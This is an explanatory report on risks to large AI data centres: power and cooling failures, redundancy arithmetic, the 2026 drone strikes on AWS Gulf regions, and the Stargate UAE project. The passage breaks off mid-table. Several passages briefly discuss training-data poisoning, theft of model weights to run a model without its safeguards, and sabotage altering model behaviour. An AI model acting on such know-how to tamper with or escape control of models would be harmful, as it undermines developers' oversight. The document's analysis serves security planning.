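# Data centre siting, power supply and hardware security as sources of risk to AI systems

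## What a large AI data centre depends on

A data centre is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The developers of the largest AI models train and run them on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and concentrate hundreds of thousands of these chips at a small number of sites. Whoever builds such a site has to decide where to put it, where its electricity will come from, how to protect the hardware and who will respond when something breaks. Those decisions affect whether the AI systems stay available and how easily an outsider could steal or tamper with them.

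Engineers usually give the size of a site as its IT power, which is the electricity the computers use, leaving out cooling and losses. The research group Epoch AI estimates it from satellite images, permits and company filings. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW) in November 2026, just ahead of Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 could easily be the larger site.

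A great deal depends on each site. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the Colossus 2 data centre holds the equivalent of 1.1 million NVIDIA H100 chips, cost about $35.8 billion, and serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### From the power line to the chip

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage and passes through a substation, where transformers step it down in stages, to 480 volts in many American designs. *Dynamic Modeling of Transmission Networks, Grid-Following Inverters, and UPS-Based AI Data Centers* (2026) models the supply from there as three parallel branches. One feeds the computers through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), one feeds the motors of the cooling system, and one feeds everything else. In this layout, the UPS battery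 backs up only the computers, not the cooling system. Further converters in the racks bring the voltage down to about one volt at the chip.

A data centre can keep running after a transformer fails. *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (2026) describes a hyperscale layout in which each block has its own transformer, diesel generator and two UPS systems, so a transformer failure affects only one block, which can run on its generator. Replacement is slow, however. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's finding that lead times for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. A site that loses a main transformer and has no spare could be short of power for much longer than its generator fuel would last.

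An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps the servers running for the first moments after the grid fails. Servers start to drop out when the voltage sags to between 50% and 70% of normal, depending on how long the sag lasts, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). The most common type of UPS, the double-conversion UPS, continuously converts the incoming alternating current into direct current and back again, with a battery between the two stages, so the servers never run directly off the grid. An "eco-mode" UPS saves energy by letting grid power through and takes over within a few milliseconds of a disturbance. Some operators also put batteries in the racks, which can supply power for tens of seconds.

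*SPARC* (2026) collects figures from standards bodies and operators on how long an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) lasts. A battery UPS lasts 5 to 10 minutes, and a rotary UPS, which relies on a spinning mass coupled to a diesel engine, lasts only 10 to 30 seconds. Switching to backup power protects the servers but can disturb the grid by suddenly removing demand. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* reports that on 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup at the same time, and demand on the grid fell by about 3,000 MW.

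When the grid fails, generators take over from the UPS, but sources differ on how quickly. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) says the generators are running a few seconds after the failure, while *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through* (2025) gives a figure of several minutes. It must be possible to start them within seconds, because a rotary UPS with a 30-second reserve would otherwise be useless. The longer figure may include the time needed to bring a whole row of engines up to speed and connect them to the load.

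Once the generators are running, fuel limits how long they can continue. The Tier Standard of the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres, requires 12 hours of fuel on site at every level of certification, and *SPARC* found one hyperscale operator that keeps up to 48 hours' worth. After that, the data centre depends on tanker deliveries. Diesel yields very roughly four kilowatt-hours of electricity per litre, so running a data centre the size of Colossus 2 for 12 hours would take nearly three million litres, not counting the power needed for cooling.

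That is one reason some developers have questioned whether they need full backup. Lawrence (2026), in *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise*, puts the cost of full-sized emergency power for the biggest campuses at tens of millions of dollars, plus testing, maintenance and refuelling. Other developers also generate their own electricity in normal operation, as xAI does with gas turbines for Colossus 2.

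In practice, the weak points are often in the backup equipment. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that 56% of operators with a recent damaging outage blamed power, up from 45% a year earlier, though only 85 operators answered the question and the earlier figure was unusually low. A companion report, *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), let respondents name up to three causes of power-related outages. Of these respondents, 39% named the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), 34% the switches that transfer a building from grid to generator, and 28% the generators. The Uptime Institute does not count a grid failure as a cause, because it holds that a data centre ought to survive one, so its figures include only causes inside the data centre. The figures also come mostly from ordinary data centres, and there are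 no good statistics yet on failures at the giant AI sites.

### From the chip to the outside air

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and AI hardware packs that heat into a much smaller space than other hardware does. The typical rack in the 2026 survey draws about 11 kilowatts, or 7.8 without a few very dense new facilities. Racks of AI chips draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, and above 100 kilowatts operators have to use liquid cooling because air cannot carry the heat away.

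Coolant usually flows through metal cold plates that sit directly on the processors. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes a mix of three parts water to one part propylene glycol, which can enter the rack as warm as 45 °C. Schulz and Ye (2026) explain in *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* that a coolant distribution unit passes heat from the racks to a separate water loop that serves the building. Chillers, cooling towers or large banks of fans then release the heat outdoors.

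When the grid fails, the UPS keeps the chips running and producing heat, but the chillers stop. Wild (2026), in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, reports simulations of such a failure by the engineering consultancy Cundall. With no UPS on the cooling equipment and no reserve of cold water, temperatures passed the industry's limits within seconds. Putting the pumps and fans on a UPS delayed the rise somewhat. A tank of chilled water helped most, and in the liquid-cooled design it kept the coolant units within limits throughout. Cundall sells this kind of modelling, but it checked the simulation against a live test in October 2025 and matched the measured water temperatures to within 0.2 °C. *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, an older laboratory study, found that losing liquid cooling can shut a data centre down in less than a minute.

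A ten-minute battery may do little to help a liquid-cooled hall unless the cooling has a matching reserve. Restarting the chillers can also be difficult. Wild mentions cases in Sydney where the water had grown so warm by the time the chillers came back on that pressure built up inside them and they tripped again within minutes.

### Spare equipment and shared causes

Operators guard against these failures by buying spare equipment. Engineers write N for the amount that exactly carries the load, N+1 for that amount plus one spare, and 2N for two complete sets. For a hall that needs four generators, N is four, N+1 is five and 2N is eight.

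Suppose each engine has a 2% chance of failing to start, independently of the others. If a hall needs four engines and has only four, it loses power in 7.8% of grid failures. Adding a fifth engine (N+1) cuts that to 0.4%. With two separate sets of four that cannot share engines (2N), both sets fail 0.6% of the time, which is slightly worse than N+1 at a much higher price. But 2N can keep the hall running when a whole set is unavailable, such as after a fire in one switch room or during maintenance. In the 2026 survey, 44% of operators most often used 2N for their power equipment and 40% used N+1.

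These calculations assume that the generators fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single event disables several at once. If the five generators of the N+1 design draw on one tank, and there is a 1% chance that its fuel is bad, the hall loses power in about 1.4% of grid failures instead of 0.4%. A sixth generator on the same tank would reduce that to 1.0%, and adding more would not reduce it further.

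Lawrence reports that Airbus's data centre in Madrid ran critically short of diesel during the Spanish blackout of 2025, because the blackout had made everyone start their generators and had also overwhelmed the fuel suppliers. A regional blackout may therefore disrupt a data centre's grid supply and its fuel deliveries at the same time.

### Training, inference and the cost of stopping

How serious an interruption is depends on whether the chips are training a model or running one. During training, the chips process a huge body of data and adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model, given enough hardware. Running a trained model to answer users' requests is called inference.

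Large training runs are synchronous. Thousands of chips compute, pause to exchange results and then compute again in step, so one failed chip can delay all the others. The exchange must be very fast, which Lawrence argues prevents operators from protecting training by spreading it across distant sites, as cloud companies do with ordinary software. Because the chips compute and pause together, the site's power demand rises and falls with them, whereas in an ordinary data centre the demands of thousands of unrelated jobs average out.

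When inference stops, users notice immediately and the operator loses revenue. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that a 100 MW site with current chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or about $270,000 an hour and $4,500 a minute. At the same rate, a site the size of Colossus 2 would lose roughly nine times as much. Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, gives industry estimates ranging from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute, which are broadly consistent with this calculation.

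Users are unlikely to notice if a training run fails (Uptime Institute, 2025), but the developer loses work. Developers limit this loss by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the run's state from which it can restart. If a 100 MW training site saves a checkpoint every hour and then loses power for four hours, it loses four hours of computing and must repeat, on average, another half hour. Priced at the same rate, that is about $1.2 million, not counting restart time. If no checkpoint survives, a month-long run costs nearly $200 million to redo. In *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments*, O’Neil (2025) records data centre operators discussing the possibility that a site failure could lose the model and force a fresh start. Keeping a checkpoint at another site removes most of this risk.

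The same operators agreed that resilience matters more once a model is serving customers than during training. Some developers have gone further and built training sites quickly and with little backup, like cryptocurrency mines. Donnellan and colleagues see a more recent trend back towards more resilient designs. The economics favour this because chips cost so much more than power equipment that the losses from idle chips soon exceed the savings on backup.

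### Kinds of harm, and whether they count as AI safety

Lost service and lost work are the most visible harms and the easiest to price. Spare generators don't prevent theft or sabotage, which are separate risks. Someone with access to the building might copy model weights or damage the servers, and a remote attacker might target the cooling and power controls over a network.

A model can also be wrong without anyone noticing. A faulty chip may return a bad result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. An attacker may slip poisoned examples into the training data. Help Net Security cites research that found attackers needed nearly the same number of poisoned examples regardless of the training set's size. Checkpoints don't help if nobody notices the fault, because they save the damaged model.

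People disagree about how much of this belongs under AI safety. On the broad view, all of it does, because when an AI system's failure harms people, it matters little whether the cause was a flaw in the model or a burnt-out power transformer. Much of the material for this view comes from the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), although the report frames the issue as national security. It counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the US public sector, where the system's output is the main basis for a decision with significant effects on citizens or national security. It also describes AI agents used in emergency response, transport, banking and healthcare, and argues that an interruption at the data centres they run on could disrupt those services too.

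On the narrower view, the term covers only what AI systems do and who controls them. A chatbot going offline causes harm similar to that of an outage at a bank or an email provider, which engineers have dealt with for decades without needing a new field. Infrastructure then affects safety only in particular cases: a thief with stolen weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, a saboteur might change how a model behaves, or a critical service might depend on AI so heavily that an outage endangers people.

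Both sides agree on that last case, so much of their disagreement is about the factual question of how many critical services would stop if the AI did. The American Security Project's figures measure adoption, which is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an agency that relies on AI for a decision may still have staff who can make it by hand for a day. Both sides would call an outage a safety matter where no such fallback exists. They disagree about whether the same is true of an ordinary power cut that sets a developer's training back a week or leaves users without a chatbot for an afternoon.

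## The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones began hitting data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Six months later, AWS told customers that it could not recover some of their data. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes the attacks as possibly the first on data centres in wartime. They are also the clearest case so far in which a site's location mattered more than the quality of its backup equipment.

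### The strikes

AWS groups its data centres into regions, and it had one region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and another in Bahrain. At 12:51 UTC on 1 March, AWS reported problems in the UAE on its public status page. Nearly five hours later it explained that "objects" had struck a data centre and started a fire. The fire department had cut power to the building, including the generators that would normally keep it running if the grid failed, and AWS was waiting for permission to restore power.

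A second UAE site lost power about 17 hours after the first. The Stack pointed out that AWS first mentioned drones nearly 36 hours after reporting the disruption. AWS then said that drones had hit two sites in the UAE directly and that another had struck close to a site in Bahrain. The strikes had damaged the buildings and their power supply, and in some cases the water used to put out fires had caused further damage.

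On 23 March Amazon reported another disruption in Bahrain from drone activity but did not immediately say whether a drone had hit the building, according to TechCentral's *AWS again disrupted by drone attacks in Middle East* (2026). On 1 April Iranian missiles struck the headquarters of the Bahraini telecoms company Batelco, which houses AWS equipment, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that the loss of a second part of AWS's Bahrain region in April took the whole region offline.

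On 21 July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said that it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nobody could verify this at the time (Aaj News, *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026). Bloomberg later found damage at two sites in satellite images, but the images did not show how severe it was (Drecksler, *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles*, 2026). The IRGC also claimed in April to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but its own statement is the only evidence.

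The IRGC said it struck the data centres because they support American military and intelligence work. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article published by Egypt Independent, notes that Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and that the IRGC published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at Berkeley, told CNN that one building can hold both military and commercial data. A bank or AI developer that rents space in such a building therefore takes on some of the risk from other tenants' contracts, probably without knowing what those contracts are.

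### Why three zones were not enough

Cloud companies expect to lose a building occasionally. AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres, and customers who need high reliability run copies of their systems in several zones. AWS has said that zones do not share generators, UPS units or air conditioning, so that even an extreme disaster should affect only one of them.

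Amazon S3, the AWS storage service, keeps data across a region's zones and can withstand the total loss of one. It ran normally on the first day, after one UAE zone failed. Once a second zone failed, customers could no longer reliably store or retrieve files.

Losing at least two of three zones is extremely unlikely if they fail independently. If each zone has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing exactly two is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and the chance of losing all three is 0.01³. The total is about 0.03%, or once in roughly 3,400 years. If a single event, such as a war, also has a 1% yearly chance of taking out at least two zones together, the total rises to about 1.03%, or about once a century, and making the individual zones more reliable would barely change it. Even if the shared event had only a 0.1% chance, it would account for about three quarters of the risk.

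More distance between the zones would not have helped much, because they have to be close enough for copies of a database to stay in step. AWS keeps the zones of a region within about 100 kilometres of one another for this reason. A signal takes about half a millisecond to cover that distance in optical fibre, and a database that waits for confirmation from another zone is delayed by the round trip every time it saves something. A gap of tens of kilometres is enough to keep a fire, a flood or a failed substation from affecting two zones, but it offers little protection from drones that can fly across the Gulf. The war also reached Bahrain, several hundred kilometres from the UAE sites, so anyone who had used one Gulf region as the backup for the other found both damaged.

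The two failures in the UAE were 17 hours apart, which gave customers some time to act, although Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, describes the strikes as simultaneous. AWS at first advised customers to use the region's other zones. Within a few hours it was also suggesting other regions, and after the second failure it urged everyone who could leave the region to do so.

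The early advice made sense for an ordinary accident. If each zone had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that either of the two remaining zones would fail within the next day would be about 1 in 18,000. But in a war, the first strike was a strong reason to expect another. A customer who moved from the first zone to the second had to move again the next morning.

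### Which services failed and who recovered

With two zones down, customers could not start new virtual servers even in the UAE region's third zone, where existing servers were still running. The failures also spread through software, because many AWS services depend on a few basic ones. AWS concentrated on restoring S3 and DynamoDB, its main database service, because other services could not recover without them. It also changed S3's software to work with the equipment that was left. By 3 March customers could save new files and read them back, but full access to older files still depended on repairs to the buildings.

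Christian lists Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank among the institutions that reported significant outages, along with the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan. Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery app with millions of users, also went down.

Most customers eventually resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying out whatever data they could still reach, according to AWS's update of 15 September. AWS has not said how many customers did neither. In the same update, AWS said it could not restore data held only in the first UAE zone or only in the Bahrain region.

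UAE customers who had spread their data over several zones, as the design encourages, still had a chance of recovering it. In Bahrain, the same precaution failed and only copies outside the region were safe, because the damage exceeded what multi-zone services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

Government agencies, banks and healthcare providers in the Gulf often have to store their data within national borders. Christian argues that customers bound by these rules had to wait out the outage because moving to a working region abroad would have broken the law.

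Much less is known about how the strikes affected AI systems. AWS's list of about 140 affected UAE services includes Bedrock, which gives customers access to models such as Anthropic's Claude, and SageMaker, which they use to build and train their own. Both still had the worst status rating in mid-November, though they may still have worked for some customers, since AWS said in April that some workloads in the region were functioning normally. AWS has not said how much AI work its UAE and Bahrain regions handled, or whether anyone lost a model or a training run. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected it. It is also unclear whether the military ran any of it in the Gulf.

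The strikes hit general cloud regions, and a strike on one of the giant AI sites would probably be harder to recover from. A developer can copy checkpoints and model weights to another continent in advance, and the Gulf strikes are a good reason to do so. But the copy is useful only if chips are free to run it, and capacity for running AI models is already scarce, according to the head of an AWS partner company quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Even on 1 March, customers leaving the first UAE zone faced delays because demand had jumped in the other two. If Colossus 2 were destroyed, its users would need to find the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips elsewhere.

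### How long repairs take

AWS's forecasts for the UAE region grew longer as it learned more about the damage.

| Date of update (2026) | Forecast for the UAE region |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Recovery "multiple hours away" |
| 2 March | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | No date; a further update "in the coming months" |

AWS promised that its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027. Between 3 March and 30 April it published nothing new about the UAE and wrote to affected customers privately, so outsiders cannot tell when it realised how bad the damage was.

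Inspectors must declare the building safe before engineers can repair or replace the equipment that brings in electricity. Engineers cannot run the servers for long until the cooling works too, and they must then check whether the stored data survived. The slowest repair determines when the site can reopen. If new chillers took six months to arrive and a main transformer took two years, the site would stand idle for two years unless it had a temporary power supply.

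AWS has not published a list of the equipment it must replace. A site that has lost a transformer must wait for a new one in the same queue as companies building new data centres, and that queue is getting longer. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes multi-year back orders for many critical data centre components.

Still, the Gulf outage is a poor measure of how long replacement takes. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and could presumably divert a transformer or some generators from another site. The continuing war seems a better explanation for much of the delay. Iran struck Bahrain again in July, and installing scarce equipment makes little sense where another missile may destroy it. A damaged site in a country at peace might reopen sooner, though a smaller company without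 Amazon's buying power might wait longer for parts.

### The Gladstone AI report

In April 2025, almost a year before the strikes, Edouard and Jeremie Harris claimed in a report that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion AI data centre out of action for six months to a year. Their firm, Gladstone AI, advises the US government on AI and security.

If that is right, the imbalance is very large. At Colossus 2's cost per megawatt, $2 billion buys a site of roughly 53 MW. The earlier estimate of nearly $200 million a month in revenue for a 100 MW site implies that such an outage would cost about $600 million to $1.3 billion in lost revenue, before any repairs.

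Outsiders cannot check the claim because the published version leaves out how the attack would work. Perrigo says the research behind the report took a year and included interviews with officials and data centre operators. The Harrises also visited a large American technology company's data centre with former special forces personnel. They say they learned of one attempt to attack a particular component, which would have shut a site for months if it had succeeded, but they do not name the site or the component.

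The report drew some criticism, but little concerned the $20,000 figure. OpenAI said claims about its security "appear outdated", in response to a former employee's account of weaknesses that could let attackers steal model weights. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also commented on hacking and theft, and agreed that AI companies were poorly matched against Chinese intelligence services.

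The Gulf strikes make part of the claim more believable. Cheap drones shut down expensive data centres, and the outage has lasted more than six months. But a state's armed forces carried out those attacks during a war, and AWS had to keep its staff out of danger while it assessed the damage. A small group attacking a site in peacetime would face police and guards, and the owner could start repairs straight away. The Gulf war did not test the report's further warning that China would hold back replacement parts during a crisis.

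### Moving, defending, burying and insuring

Customers first responded by moving their workloads to other regions, which worked for most of them. AWS first recommended Europe, and later added the United States and Asia Pacific. Christian expects more companies to pay for standby systems in a second region or with a second cloud provider, and thinks governments may relax their data laws to allow backups abroad.

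The extra distance matters less for AI than for many other services. A round trip between Dubai and Frankfurt takes at least 50 milliseconds in fibre. That delay would badly slow a database that had to wait for each reply, but a chatbot user would hardly notice it in an answer that takes several seconds. Data laws and finding spare chips are harder problems for AI services.

Governments can also try to shoot drones down. The UAE had American Patriot and THAAD missile-defence systems before the war, but drones still reached two AWS sites. A data centre is a large fixed target, so a defence has to stop nearly every drone. If it stopped 95% of them, an attack by 20 drones would still have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. At 99%, the chance would be 18%. Air defences also have to cover cities, airports and military bases, so a government must decide how much priority to give a private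 company's servers. Developers thinking of placing frontier computing in the Gulf have this to consider, among other things.

The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Rock would protect the servers and their data, which would have helped the customers who lost data in the strikes. It would do less to keep services running, because heat still has to reach the outside air, generators need air and exhaust, and power lines usually arrive above ground. An attacker could stop the computers without hitting them by destroying the cooling towers and the substation. For buildings above ground, Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that there is little anyone can do to harden them against bombs and drones, because they are essentially large warehouses.

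Insurance affects whether companies build data centres. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh said that some clients were reconsidering projects and that some insurers were unwilling to take on certain risks. Ordinary property policies commonly exclude acts of war, so owners need separate cover, and its price has risen sharply. Even owners who can buy it cannot transfer all of the risk to insurers. This is a bigger problem for AI data centres than for ordinary ones because more money is concentrated at each site. Insuring Colossus 2 for its full cost, for example, would require about $35.8 billion of cover.

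## Stargate UAE: placing frontier computing in another country

Stargate UAE is an AI data centre in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 1,000 MW, roughly that of the largest site now operating anywhere. It is the first phase of a 5,000 MW campus that the American and Emirati governments announced in May 2025. Work on the data centre was already under way when Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in March 2026. War is one risk of building there. Another is that an American company that installs its chips and models in the UAE gives up some control over them, because the country has its own laws, police and electricity supply.

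### The project and its chips

G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42 and is also the UAE's national security adviser, so the builder is hardly independent of the host government. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of the first phase at $30 billion. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States. Saudi Arabia reached its own agreement with President Trump in the same month. Its state-backed company Humain plans more than 6,000 MW of capacity, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf data centre projects press ahead despite the risks of war* (2026).

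In early December 2026, Stargate UAE was not yet in service. G42's data centre company had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW and was starting to test their equipment, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ran an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on slightly more than 200 MW. At the same ratio, Stargate UAE's full 1,000 MW would power about half a million such chips.

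In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) reports that the US and UAE governments reached a preliminary deal in 2025 covering hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Exporters still needed licences until July 2026, when the US Commerce Department dropped that requirement for UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), sets no limit on the number of chips. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the department extends them. The department expects the two companies either to become American by then or to apply again, but the rule does not specify what becoming American would involve.

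In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its location. Two people told Reuters the map was accurate and that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war. By September, Emirati officials were rethinking the rest of the campus. Four of Reuters' sources expected a network of sites across the country instead of a single one, and officials were considering putting the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

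Dispersal would make it harder for Iran to destroy everything at once. It suits inference better than training, because a synchronous training run needs its chips close together.

### What the host country controls

Both American and Emirati law apply to the site. American export law still applies to the chips once they are in the UAE, so G42 would need a licence to pass them to an Emirati company that is not on the approved list. Emirati law covers the building and everyone who works in it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates, and that even close allies' laws do not always align with American interests. If an Emirati ministry ordered a data centre manager to hand over something that American law forbids exporting, the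 manager would have to break one law or the other, and only the UAE could arrest them immediately.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a campus that G42 builds and operates "in partnership with several US companies". It does not specify who runs the server halls day to day. Even if Americans do, the UAE decides which foreign engineers get visas, and its police and armed forces protect the site. If the two governments fell out, the operator would have no guards able to keep the UAE's forces out.

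The UAE government could stop the computers without entering the building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain that Emirati officials can direct state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority, which is one reason construction there is fast. They could presumably also direct a utility to cut a project off. Generators would keep the site running only until their fuel ran out, and the government could also stop fuel deliveries.

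The UAE government could seize the chips outright. American export law would be a weaker obstacle than one might expect, because the July rule approves the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces, to receive advanced chips without a licence. Some restrictions on how they use the chips would still apply. The stronger deterrent is that seized hardware loses value quickly without new chips, spare parts and software from American suppliers. The UAE would also risk its alliance with the United States during a war with Iran.

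Secret access is harder to deter than a seizure. Everyone would notice a seizure, but an order to one local employee to copy a file or connect a device might never be discovered, so the host could benefit without facing diplomatic consequences.

### What the company keeps there

How much a thief or a hostile host country could gain depends on what the data centre is used for. Brookings says the useful question is which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and on what terms.

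Training a frontier model abroad would expose more than any other use of the site. The site would hold the unfinished weights, the checkpoints, the training code and at least some of the data, so a thief could steal a model before its release and learn the methods for making the next one. Tampering with the training data might also change the model's behaviour everywhere its developer later used it.

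Inference is less safe than it may look, because the chips need the model's full weights to answer even one question. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Encryption protects the file in storage and makes copying harder, but an attacker who physically holds the machine can defeat some of the chips' own protections. An inference site also exposes users' conversations, but it needn't hold the training code or data, and sabotage there would affect only the users it serves.

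A company could also use a foreign site only for work of little value to a thief, such as running models whose weights anyone can already download. An outage would still be costly, and the chips would still be worth stealing. Brookings notes that chips such as Nvidia's H100 are portable enough to smuggle.

Stargate UAE seems to be meant mainly for inference on valuable models. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said it will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced AI. OpenAI could reduce the risk by keeping its newest models in the United States and serving older ones from Abu Dhabi, but then the UAE would not get the access to the most advanced AI that Ellison described. The July rule does not prohibit training there.

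Being close to users is a weak reason to accept this exposure. The Commerce Department says nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, but chatbot users in that area would hardly notice the extra delay from a site in Europe. Laws that require data to stay in the country are a better reason.

### The case for building in the Gulf

The economic argument rests mostly on speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, modelled the returns on the same 100 MW data centre in ten countries over twelve years. The time needed to get the site running affected returns more than electricity prices, taxes or tariffs did. In the United States, a one-year delay cost $543 million, about 5.5% of the project's value, while doubling the price of electricity cost $441 million. A late site loses months of sales and may leave borrowed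 money earning nothing. If its owner develops models, the delay also slows work on its next model.

The UAE ranked first. A typical project there took about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. It was worth roughly $350 million, or 3.5%, more than an American project. Based on the model's estimate of the cost of delay, finishing two months sooner explains only about a third of that difference. Other differences between the countries, such as taxes, presumably explain the rest.

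These figures leave out the war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also tried two war scenarios, which they call highly uncertain:

| Assumption or result | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computers | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance per year, as a share of capital cost | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with a US site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

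Insurance could cost more than even the long-war scenario assumes. The same paper cites a price of $5 million for $100 million of war cover in the Gulf after the fighting began, five times the rate in that scenario. If that price is annual, insuring all of a $30 billion site would cost $1.5 billion a year. But few owners would insure everything, and the price may have fallen since.

The Gulf also has an advantage in capital and political support. Its state investment funds can pay for very large projects, while some American counties have banned new data centres and several states are considering bans. There are alternatives within the United States. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed 22 American sites for their power potential. Most showed moderate promise, and two in Texas and one in Missouri ranked highest.

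Supporters also argue that American chips keep allies away from Chinese suppliers, and the UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China is a real concession. But China could hardly have offered an equivalent campus. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's AI chip production at 1–4% of the American total in 2025, and expect 1–2% in 2026. They add that China has enough land and electricity at home to run every chip it can plausibly make. Chinese companies could still have sold the UAE models and cloud services, so the deal may do more to keep those out of the country than to keep out Chinese chips.

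The Carnegie paper mainly recommends that democracies build more computing capacity together, because the countries that host that capacity will help decide how people use AI. It ranks the UAE first on returns but does not argue for moving AI to the Gulf.

### The case against

When a company calculates its returns on a site, it leaves out much of the harm that theft would cause. If someone stole a frontier model and used it for cyberattacks, the developer would lose some business, but the victims would suffer most of the harm. A site can therefore be a good investment for its owner even if it leaves everyone else worse off.

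Brookings adds that the host gains leverage. It compares the danger, with some reservations, to the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, and suggests that the United States could end up with new commitments to defend data centres abroad. The UAE's leverage depends on the size of the project. At the earlier estimate of nearly $200 million a month for each 100 MW, users would lose about $400 million a month in revenue if the first two buildings were shut down, and close to $10 billion a month if the full 5,000 MW campus were. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing capacity could give a country real bargaining power if it could credibly threaten to switch that capacity off.

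Brookings also worries that leaving would be slow and expensive. That is true of the buildings and power plants, but computers account for 70–80% of a data centre's capital cost, and operators replace them every three to six years. A company that lost confidence in the UAE could install its next generation of chips elsewhere and stop upgrading the old site. But it would need another site with enough power available, and companies looked to the Gulf because such sites are scarce.

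The Brookings paper does not estimate how likely any of this is. It sets out questions for a nine-month research project funded by Google's charitable arm. Google is one of the companies with approval to receive chips in the UAE.

### Safeguards and what outsiders can check

Under the old system, American officials could attach conditions to each licence. Approved companies no longer need a licence for their chips, so the general rules matter more. The July rule does not cover chip counts, location checks or staff vetting.

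| Safeguard | Position in late 2026 | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Approved recipients | In force | The names on the public list |
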